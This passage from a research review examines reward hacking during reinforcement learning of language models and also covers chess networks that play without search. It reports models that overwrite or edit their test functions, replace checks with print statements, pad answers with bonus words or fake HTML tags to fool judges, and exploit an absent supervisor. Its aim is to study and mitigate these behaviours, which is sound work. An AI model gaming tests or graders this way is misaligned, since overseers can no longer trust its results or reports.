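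Next, consider pairs of actions sampled from the policy. A pair is *sharp* if the two actions lie within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Proposition 3.3 limits how often such pairs occur. It assumes that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most β per unit of distance between actions. The slope at the mean action is then at most

G = ℓ/D + βD/2 + β × (average size of Z).

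A sharp pair needs an average slope of more than K/δ between its two actions. If K/δ is larger than G, no sharp pair can occur within a radius

r = (K/δ − G)/β

of the mean action. At least one of the two actions must fall outside that radius, so

P(sharp pair) ≤ 2 × P(size of Z > r).

A smaller ℓ makes G smaller and the safe radius larger. A larger β weakens the guarantee, because the slope can then rise quickly within a short distance of the mean.

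Proposition 3.4 connects sharp pairs to errors in the proxy. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer one answer to another with probability s(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's true reward minus the second's. The proxy predicts preferences with the same formula, using its own rewards in place of the true ones. Its Bradley–Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that people chose.

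Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two actions within δ of each other then differ by at most Lδ in true reward, so people should be nearly indifferent between them if Lδ is small. A proxy that separates them by more than K is overconfident. For K greater than Lδ, the proposition shows that

excess loss ≥ 2[s(K) − s(Lδ)]² × P(sharp pair),

where the excess is relative to the true reward. If Lδ is 0.1, people prefer the better answer at most 52.5 percent of the time. If K is 2, the proxy predicts at least 88.1 percent for one of the two. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.025. For comparison, a proxy that always predicted 50 percent would have a total loss of 0.69.

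The assumptions suit robot control better than language models. Language models choose discrete tokens, so their policies aren't Gaussian and there is no obvious distance between answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for example in a model's internal representations, so that reformatting an answer would leave it close to the original. They concede that in a mathematics problem only one answer may deserve any reward. The true reward then changes abruptly between similar answers, so a large difference in proxy reward between them no longer shows that the proxy is wrong.

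### What happened when they trained with the penalty

The group's first experiment meets the commenter's request for two reward models. Language models learned to summarize Reddit posts using a trained proxy reward model, while a separate "gold" reward model served as the ground truth. The researchers used a KL penalty instead of an explicit gradient penalty, and reset its reference to the current policy at intervals, usually every 200 steps. In a run with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm jumped after each reset while the reward climbed, then fell once the reward had levelled off. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss fell with it, as did sharpness, measured as the largest loss of reward among 32 random changes to the weights.

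This model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent for ordinary GRPO with a fixed KL penalty. Resets also helped two of the three other models, but made no real difference for a Qwen model that already won 82.5 percent of comparisons. Resetting the reference lets the policy drift further, as does weakening the penalty. In theory, resetting i times has the same optimal policy as dividing the penalty's strength by i, but weakening the penalty didn't match the result. After about 1,200 steps the two approaches had earned similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. How training reached a given proxy reward therefore affected the true reward.

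The group then replaced the KL penalty with the explicit gradient penalty. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, another language model compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, either a fixed rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge supplied the reward for correctness, and the table shows true accuracy.

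| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion (win rate) | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion (win rate) | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
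| GSM8K, judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The clearest exploit appeared when the judge was the grader. Without a penalty, the smaller model's scores from the judge rose sharply, while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Training lowered the larger model's accuracy from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. Unpenalized training with the fixed rule as grader had raised the same model's accuracy to 72.9 percent, so the judge caused the collapse.

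In the smaller model's run, the gradient norm started rising when the hacking began. This fits the theory, but the norm also jumped after each reset in the summarizing experiment, while the model was learning useful behaviour, so a rising norm isn't specific to exploits.

The two-option example used earlier for takeover times shows why. If a behaviour with probability p earns H more than its alternative, the slope of the average reward is Hp(1 − p). This slope is small while the behaviour is rare, largest when p is one half, and small again once the behaviour dominates. The gradient norm would therefore rise and then fall during any takeover, whether the behaviour was honest or an exploit. A policy that had fully adopted an exploit would have a small gradient.

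The same example shows what the penalty does. Training now maximizes

Hp − γH²p²(1 − p)².

The reward grows in proportion to H and the penalty in proportion to H². If γH is below about 5.2, the penalty slows a rare behaviour's spread but does not stop it from taking over. If γH is 10, a rare behaviour stops spreading at about 6 percent, although one that starts above about 40 percent still takes over. So the penalty holds back behaviours with a large reward advantage, which helps if the largest advantages come from exploits, as the bonus-word post assumed. It would also hold back a legitimate breakthrough with the same H.

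In the experiments, the penalty doesn't seem to have reduced honest skill much. It raised accuracy even with the fixed rule, where models without a penalty focused too much on an easy reward for formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6 percent with the penalty and 54.8 percent without it. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent with the penalty and fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent without it. Ackermann and colleagues call the focus on easy problems a form of reward hacking, which stretches the term because the grader was correct.

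The gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is less certain. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for the mathematics tasks, and only the half-billion-parameter results on those tasks are averages over three runs. On AlpacaFarm, they repeated the whole procedure twice more for the middle-sized model. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, but reference resets beat both when the reward model was most accurate.

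### Image generators and noisy weights

A second test, from *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026), measures sharpness more directly. It used image generators trained to score highly on a network that predicts human preferences. The gradient of the reward passes back through the image, which gives the exact direction to change each pixel to raise the score. An exploit here resembles an adversarial example, a small change that greatly raises the score without improving the picture.

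They defined sharpness as the largest drop in reward within a small distance of an image, averaged over images. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one preference model, they also scored its images with two others. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with one of these scores and −0.67 with the other. These correlations were measured over the course of training, and any two quantities that drift in opposite directions over time will be negatively correlated, so they are weaker evidence of a causal link than their size suggests.

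The pair then trained on a flattened reward, the lowest reward within a small distance of each image, and made a similar adjustment for changes in the weights. Each adjustment helped alone, and the two together helped most. On one set of prompts, a method called AlignProp raised the score it was trained on from 23.57 to 24.93, while one of the two independent scores fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, the training score rose to 32.02 and that independent score to 21.53. Ordinary training had stopped at a sharp peak far below the best available, so avoiding sharp peaks didn't mean accepting a lower training score. The evaluation relied mostly on other preference models, and Kim and Sim describe their study with 17 human judges as too small for firm conclusions.

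Evolution strategies provide indirect evidence about whether reward hacks are at sharp optima in the weights, because they average the reward over many copies of a network with slightly different weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied them to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 copies at a time. When they trained models to give concise answers, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward unless they added a further penalty, while those trained with evolution strategies kept behaving reasonably. They attribute this to the averaging, arguing that a distribution of networks is harder to push into an exploit than a single network.

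That explanation implies that the exploits were at sharp optima in parameter space. But the methods also explore differently. In evolution strategies, each perturbed copy of the network always gave its most likely answer, whereas reinforcement learning samples varied answers from one network. Evolution strategies might therefore have avoided the exploits because the copies rarely produced them, whether or not the optima were sharp.

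### Flat but wrong optima

If the true reward changes slowly, sharp pairs imply that the proxy is inaccurate, but the absence of sharp pairs doesn't imply that it is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might favour flat but incorrect maxima, in which case it could even cause reward hacking while a low gradient norm gave false reassurance. They didn't see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy with such maxima.

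Such proxies are easy to construct. Suppose a reward model gives slightly more credit for every extra paragraph. A policy could drift towards absurdly long answers without meeting a steep rise in reward. The earlier extremal example, with a proxy of x and a goal of x − 0.01x³, behaves the same way. At x = 20, one more unit of x raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the goal by more than 11. The proxy is less steep than the goal there, so its slope doesn't reveal the hack.

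The small-network experiment that two participants ran in reply to Garrabrant's 2019 question also produced Goodhart effects, though they did not deliberately build in any spikes. Their "true" function was a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of ten units each. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could learn them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same design, trained to match the true function at 50 random points.

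They then drew a million random inputs and recorded their proxy and true values. From the same starting points, they took 50 gradient steps to increase the proxy. To compare the two sets, they grouped points with nearly equal proxy values and averaged the results over ten repetitions. At equal proxy values, the points found by gradient ascent mostly had lower true values than those found by sampling. As a check, they also picked the best of 100 random points by proxy value, which gave the same true values as plain sampling, as expected.

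The result reversed when they trained the proxy to match the true function's *gradient* at the sampled points instead of its value. Climbing then found points with higher true values than sampling did. The proxy's slope is the true function's slope plus the error's slope, and climbing follows whichever is larger. Matching values at 50 points in ten dimensions leaves the slopes between them poorly constrained, while matching gradients corrects the slopes directly. Gradient matching also gives the proxy ten numbers per point instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information.

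Garrabrant's suspicion was therefore right for one kind of proxy and wrong for another, even with the same kind of true function. The participants didn't measure the sharpness of the points they reached, so the experiment doesn't show whether the misleading maxima were narrow. They also searched over inputs directly, as in the rocket example, so there was no policy whose weights could make an exploit harder to learn.

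### Ordinary training reached the sharp peaks

If exploits tend to be sharp, a bias against sharpness protects against them in principle. Results with gradient penalties and flattened rewards support this for several kinds of proxy. Ordinary training already has some of this bias. Ackermann and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent implicitly regularizes the gradient, mostly late in training, and they relied on this effect in their experiments with resets.

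The natural bias, however, was too weak to prevent the exploits. Ordinary training put the bonus word in 85 percent of outputs and reduced a competent mathematics model to 1.9 percent accuracy. In each case, researchers had to add a penalty or change the method to suppress the exploit. These results therefore aren't evidence that networks miss sharp exploits without such intervention.

Researchers can only study exploits that training finds, so this evidence has a selection effect. The experiments show that ordinary training finds some sharp exploits despite networks' natural bias toward smooth, simple functions, but they wouldn't detect any others, including sharper ones, that this bias caused it to miss.

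The exploits that policies found were probably easy for a network to generalize. A bonus word, extra brackets and invented tags can work in much the same way on every prompt. These exploits may be sharp optima in parameter space, but as functions of the state they are close to the master code.

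## How long does training take to find an exploit?

A policy can learn an exploit only after producing it at least once. How long that takes is easiest to study in language models that learn to program, because researchers can count the rollouts and check every program against a complete set of tests.

### A model that could overwrite its tests

The forum post *Steering RL Training* describes using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with four billion parameters. The training set was 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise for coding interviews. Each prompt ended with a note that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The model never saw this function, but if its answer defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one. The model could therefore write its own tests and pass them,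 though the prompt didn't mention this loophole.

Before training, 0.09 percent of the model's outputs were hacks or attempted hacks. After about 80 to 100 training steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run the researchers observed. They then tested the trained models on new problems, giving the test function one of ten other names. The models hacked 79 percent of the time, and in another 14 percent of cases they solved the problem but also wrote their own test function. So the models had learned more than a fixed string and, as with the grader that printed its codes at the end of each task, could copy what they needed from the prompt.

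Each training step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. At a rate of 0.09 percent, the model would make about one attempt every four steps. By step 80, it would have made about 18 attempts even if the rate had never risen. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear on average once every 3,900 steps. The whole run lasted 200 steps, or 51,200 rollouts, so it would have had about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one example.

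The figure of 0.09 percent includes failed attempts, so the first hack to earn a reward may have taken longer than four steps. But some attempts accompanied correct solutions, which earned the full reward, so training also reinforced the habit of writing a test function. In another experiment, the researchers used a perfect detector to remove every successful hack from the updates. Attempts kept becoming more common anyway, and the final models still hacked 0.9 percent of the time, so part of the exploit could evidently spread without any reward for the complete exploit.

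The prompt made the exploit easier to find by naming the function to replace. The researchers consider this realistic, since real coding tasks often name the functions or files that check the solution. Small changes in wording may affect the hacking rate. When the prompt also explained that run_tests() would raise an error if any test failed, the rate after training was only about 21 percent, although the researchers tried this version just once.

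The problems were also difficult. The researchers had removed those that the model always solved, and only about 20 percent of its attempts at the rest succeeded. An honest solution and a successful hack both earned 3.5 points, while a failed program in the right format earned 0.5. If three honest solutions pass alongside a hack in a group of 16 rollouts, the hack's advantage under GRPO is about 1.7, less than half what it would be if only the hack passed. On the hardest problems, where every honest attempt fails, training can reinforce only the hack.

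The range of 80 to 100 steps comes from an environment designed to show hacking. The researchers chose problems hard enough to produce it within a reasonable number of steps. A later conference paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a second environment that induces hacking in the same model. That environment uses medical conversations in which flattering agreement earns part of the reward.

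### Twenty-six exploits instead of one

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a broader attempt to produce hacking, which mostly failed. It used about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether a program really works. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gives the program, so the program can swap those inputs for ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

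EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs it let the models try again after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless EleutherAI prompted them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that gap overstated the hacking, because many programs that passed only the flawed grader were genuine attempts with bugs it missed.

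| | Test-overwriting experiment | EleutherAI's testbed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B |
| **Exploits** | One, which works on every problem | 26 types, each with its own flawed grader |
| **Clue in the prompt** | The name of the test function | A hint disguised as a specification, log or error message |
| **Result** | Hacks outnumber correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps | Little or no hacking unless the prompt asks for it |

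The number of exploits could explain much of the difference. The 26 types are spread over 750 problems, or about 29 problems each. If a success on one problem helps only with problems of the same type, the policy can learn each exploit from only those 29 or so problems, whereas it can learn the test-overwriting exploit from all 992. The policy may also find hacks just as often overall but have the reinforcement divided among 26 behaviours, so that none becomes common.

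The hints probably mattered too. A model has to recognize a fake log entry as a clue before it can try the exploit, but a model that reads the name of a test function may write a function with that name without looking for a loophole. Asking the models to look for hacks made them try the exploits more often, and that was enough to produce hacking even though the graders, the rewards and the difficulty of the exploits stayed the same. This is good evidence that the models had missed the exploits because they rarely tried them.

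EleutherAI suspects that the model family is part of the reason. It fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to hack, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Qwen models may therefore be less likely to carry hacking over from one exploit to another without being asked. This fits the quick takeover in Qwen3-4B, because a single exploit that works everywhere requires no such transfer.

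Variety in the exploits doesn't prevent hacking by itself. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, two much larger models, reliably learned to hack on a large set of coding environments. The researchers had built some of these environments to make the hacks as diverse as possible. An experiment that changed only the number of exploit types, keeping the model and the clues fixed, would show how much variety slows discovery.

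### Supplying the hack in advance

Another way to test how much rarity matters is to make an exploit more likely before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did this with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received two files, one with the puzzle and one with a program that checked the answer. It could solve the puzzle honestly, change the numbers or the target, or edit the program to always report success.

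The group first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at solving puzzles.

The group then fine-tuned the six resistant models on 15,599 worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of these answers (roughly 190) were hacks. The OpenAI model had sometimes cheated unprompted when it couldn't find a solution, and the researchers had kept every answer that passed the check, as is common practice. After this fine-tuning, the six models still almost never hacked. But once reinforcement learning began, hacking emerged within about 100 steps in most of them, and it peaked at 80 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

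As a control, the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout. Both runs had the same loophole and reward, so the few examples of hacking in the original data caused the difference.

A hacking rate near zero before reinforcement learning is weak evidence of safety. A sample of a few hundred outputs will usually contain neither a behaviour with a probability of one in ten thousand nor one with a probability of one in a billion, but only the more common one is likely to appear during a training run of ordinary length.

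In another test, the group fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 answers, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. All three models started hacking earlier when the share of hacks was larger. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80 percent of the time regardless of the share. The two Qwen models eventually hacked about 19 and 40 percent of the time when trained on 5 percent hacks, compared with 45 to 52 percent when trained on the larger shares.

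The fine-tuning examples also influenced which exploit a model learned. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always edited the checking program. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without examples, changed the target to match an expression it could already compute. That exploit is close to an honest attempt, since the model does some arithmetic, misses the target and then changes the target. This may be why reinforcement learning could find it without examples.

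Even with examples, Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Qwen3-4B's hacking rate stayed below 20 percent. Qwen3-4B had learned to overwrite its tests within 100 steps on the LeetCode problems, so how easily a model finds exploits depends on the task as well as on the model.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied environments that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. The Anthropic researchers deliberately taught a model about several hacks, including the line of code that ends a program before its tests run. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They describe teaching the model either by explaining the hacks in the prompt or by training it beforehand on synthetic documents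 that described them, such as invented news articles and research papers.

In one condition of the replication, the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them. All four models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from the GPT-OSS family, still learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty. With about 70,000 synthetic documents and no hints in the prompt, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did in its two runs. All four models learned to hack when the documents were combined with the prompt.

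The documents had taught the models about the hacks but mostly hadn't made the models more likely to use them. A policy can therefore have learned about an exploit and still produce it too rarely for training to reinforce it. The group also had to choose harder problems to get consistent hacking, keeping those on which a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only about 5 percent. For the models trained on documents, it sampled larger groups of rollouts and loosened GRPO's clipping limit to encourage exploration. These studies show what happens once a policy can find a hack, but not how long a policy that has learned nothing about it would take to find it.

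### Failed hacks and scarce honest reward

A policy may also attempt a hack many times before it finds a version that works. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the test function, but didn't prompt them to. The models rewrote the tests in many rollouts from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass.

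In the first few steps, attempts to hack were common but rarely succeeded. By about step 10, both models had largely given up hacking and were trying to solve the problems. After about step 25, they returned to hacking with a better method, replacing the checks with print statements, which can't fail. Both models gave up hacking and later returned to it in all five of their runs. Discovery therefore depends on the rate of *rewarded* hacks, not the rate of attempts.

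Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of them and still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner at lower limits because fewer correct solutions competed with the exploit, even though the exploit was no easier to produce.

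The order of the problems can have a similar effect. Deng and colleagues chose four orderings of the same training problems that their simulator predicted would delay hacking. In real training, runs with these orderings took 96.6 percent longer on average to reach the point where half of the rollouts were hacks than runs with four standard orderings and the same loophole. They also solved slightly more problems honestly before that point.

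In some tasks, the exploit is easier to find than the honest solution. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on small maps written as text. In one task, the agent had to drive a boat around a track and earned points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It could also earn points by moving back and forth over a single arrow. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and models of every size settled on moving back and forth.

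This exploit earned the two largest models about 22 points, whereas the researchers estimate that completing laps would have earned about 50 under the same flawed reward. The models missed the highest-scoring behaviour, as the reply to Goodhart arguments predicts, but here that behaviour was the intended one. Neither model completed a lap during training, so the reward could not reinforce it. A small entropy bonus made no difference, and one ten times larger made the models' outputs incoherent. Training used groups of only four rollouts, so rare behaviour had little chance to appear.

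### Sudden shifts as capability grows

If rarity protects a policy from an exploit, the protection may disappear as the policy becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an early study of this, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different capability on flawed rewards in several simulated tasks. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some tasks, agents above a certain level of capability adopted a different strategy, and their true reward fell sharply. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, for example, larger networks learned to stop self-driving cars on a slip road. This kept traffic on the motorway moving quickly but increased the average journey time.

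Steady improvement on each part of the task can produce such a jump without a sudden change in what the network prefers to learn. When the policy gets each step right half the time, the 20-step exploit succeeds once in a million attempts, or about once every 4,100 training steps with 256 rollouts each. If the policy gets each step right 70 percent of the time, the exploit succeeds about once every five training steps. At 90 percent, it succeeds about 31 times in every training step.

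Recent experiments with language models haven't shown a clear threshold of this kind. In the boat race, models of every size found the exploit. In another map task, a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. The smaller models took it whenever the supervisor was absent and scored close to zero on the hidden measure of safety, while the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 25 out of 40. The larger model still exploited the supervisor's absence, but it behaved no worse than the smaller models. The comparison is rough because Çağatan and Zhao stopped the largest runs on both tasks before they had fully converged.

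Hacking didn't closely track model size in the Countdown results either. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to hack without examples, while several larger ones didn't. After fine-tuning on examples, the larger Qwen models hacked the most, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. Deng and colleagues predicted takeover times for a 4-billion-parameter model from runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which would have been difficult if training worked very differently at the two sizes.

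None of these is a strong test of the 2022 pattern, because the models cover a limited range of sizes and many of the exploits were easy enough for the smallest models. A threshold could appear only with an exploit that larger models can complete and small ones can't.

### Rarity, narrowness and complexity

Rarity, narrowness and complexity often occur together, so experiments that separate them are useful. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to earn high scores from another language model. They added one known flaw to the scoring at a time, a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a particular feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They tested each flaw on general instructions and on health questions, which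 gave eight combinations.

Each of these exploits was the same across prompts, so a preference for smooth functions should not have made the model miss any of them. The model still took between 68 and 478 steps to start hacking in six of the combinations, and it never did in the other two. One of those two gave a bonus for blessings in answers to general instructions. Qwen3-4B produced suitable blessings 98.7 percent of the time when asked, so the exploit was simple and easy to carry out. Wang and colleagues suggest that training missed it because the model rarely wrote blessings in that kind of task.

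In the six combinations that led to hacking, it tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. The group measured this early in training with an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does. If a feature appears in 20 percent of good answers and 11 percent of bad ones, the odds are about 1:4 and 1:8, and the ratio is about 2. On general instructions, favoured words had a ratio of 1.09 and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. Across the six combinations, the ratio and the starting time had a rank correlation of −0.83, although six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

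Training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that often accompanies good work probably becomes more common before the policy has learned to exploit it. For example, a policy could write test functions more often because they tend to appear in correct programs. In that case, the feature's probability at the start of training understates how soon it will become common.

Complexity had a clearer effect on how quickly hacking spread after discovery. The fixed format was the hardest feature, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66 percent of the time when asked. On general instructions, hacking with the format spread unusually slowly once it had begun. But it began at step 301, well before hacking with self-praise, even though the model could produce self-praise 95 percent of the time.

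Complexity can also delay discovery by making an exploit rarer. In its work on *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some exploits and measured how often it used others. Near the start of training, about 10,000 attempts produced only two exploits, each of a different type. Four other types didn't appear until much later, and these were generally more complicated, with some exceptions. Because the training was supervised, the results show how likely the exploits became, but reinforcement learning might have found them in a different order.

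The model's written reasoning also suggests that it found the first exploits by accident. At an early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of the 56 successful exploits came with reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, only 17 percent of the 192 successful exploits did. A policy may therefore find an exploit that it would have been unlikely to plan, so the difficulty of planning an exploit is a poor guide to how long training will take to find it.

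An exploit's narrowness only weakly predicts how long a language model will take to find it in training, because language models don't choose at random among all possible texts. The bonus word "Nietzsche" was one of tens of thousands of possible choices, but the prompt was about existential philosophers, and ordinary training found the word easily. In the test-overwriting experiment, many functions earned the reward, so the exploit wasn't especially narrow.

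The best single predictor of whether training finds an exploit is how often the starting policy produces a version of it that earns the reward. The strongest evidence comes from EleutherAI's prompts and the filtered Countdown data, because both changed how likely the model was to hack without changing the exploit or its reward. The starting rate is less useful for predicting when an exploit takes over. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) proposes treating reward hacking as a matter of training dynamics, and Deng and colleagues credit it with showing that the initial frequency of hacking is informative. In Deng and colleagues' own runs, however, the initial frequency did not reliably predict the timing.

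The experiments also cover only a limited range of exploit probabilities. The runs that Deng and colleagues recorded averaged about 59,000 rollouts each. A run of that length has a 95 percent chance of producing an exploit at least once if the exploit's probability stays at about one in 20,000 per rollout, but only about a 6 percent chance if it stays at one in a million. A run with a thousand times as many rollouts would have a 95 percent chance of producing an exploit with a probability of one in 20 million.

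## What does a policy miss without search, and does search at run time recover it?

In chess, researchers can test directly what a trained policy misses by comparing its moves with the best ones. If a position contains a forced checkmate, a program can prove it by checking every reply. In other positions, a strong engine's choice may not be perfect, but it is a much better guide than anything researchers have for unknown flaws in a reward. The best move depends sharply on the state, since shifting one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. But it isn't an especially narrow target among the available actions, because a typical position has only about 30 legal moves.

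### A chess player that doesn't look ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to play chess without looking ahead in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). For training data, they took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, so making all 15.3 billion estimates one after another would have taken about 24 years.

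Transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. A network scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's replies. The group tested the networks on 10,000 puzzles, each with one clearly winning line, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions appeared in the training data, so the networks couldn't have memorized most of the answers.

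| Player | Search at run time | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
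| Leela Chess Zero, 400 search steps | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. By the usual formula, Stockfish would take about 98 percent of the points against the smallest transformer and 91 percent against the largest. In fast games on Lichess, the largest transformer reached 2,895 against people, a grandmaster's level, but only 2,299 against other programs. These two ratings aren't directly comparable because the groups of opponents differ.

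Larger networks missed fewer solutions, with the failure rate falling from 11.1 percent to 5.5 and then 4.6 percent. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but these rates fit a pattern in which each doubling in size removes about a sixth of the failures. If that pattern continued, matching Stockfish's failure rate of 0.2 percent would take a network more than 100,000 times as large as the biggest one. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would close the gap. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same three networks against Stockfish at 2,403, 2,584 and 2,505, from smallest to largest, so the largest network was not the strongest there.

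Some of the remaining errors came from the training data. Stockfish gives no winning percentage when it finds a forced mate, so the group recorded every forced mate as a 100 percent chance of winning. The training data therefore didn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and the networks sometimes made aimless moves in positions they had already won. To address this, the group had Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in such positions.

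The networks also relied on familiar positions. The smallest network's rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces at the start. This fits Millidge's view that an amortized policy is limited by how well its network generalizes.

### Which moves the networks miss

In every band of puzzle difficulty, Stockfish solved the most puzzles, and DeepMind's transformer solved fewer than Leela and AlphaZero. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives exact figures for a newer network that also plays without search. The network comes from the open-source Leela engine project and is described in *Chessformer* (2026). It solved 93.9 percent of 100,000 puzzles, but only 60.0 percent of those rated 2,400 or higher. A puzzle's rating reflects how often people solve it.

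Forced mates show the same decline. The network solved 99.9 percent of mates in one move, 98.8 percent of mates in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. This decline is too large to come only from the number of moves required. If the network found every move as reliably as it finds a mate in one, it would solve 99.7 percent of mates in five, so the early moves must be harder to find. After the first correct move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If those positions are about as hard as the mate-in-four puzzles, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75 percent of the time.

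In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off which move an earlier Leela network would have played at each of its layers. In many of the puzzles the network failed, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the final layers switched to another. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. Of these, 57 percent involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the puzzles the network solved.

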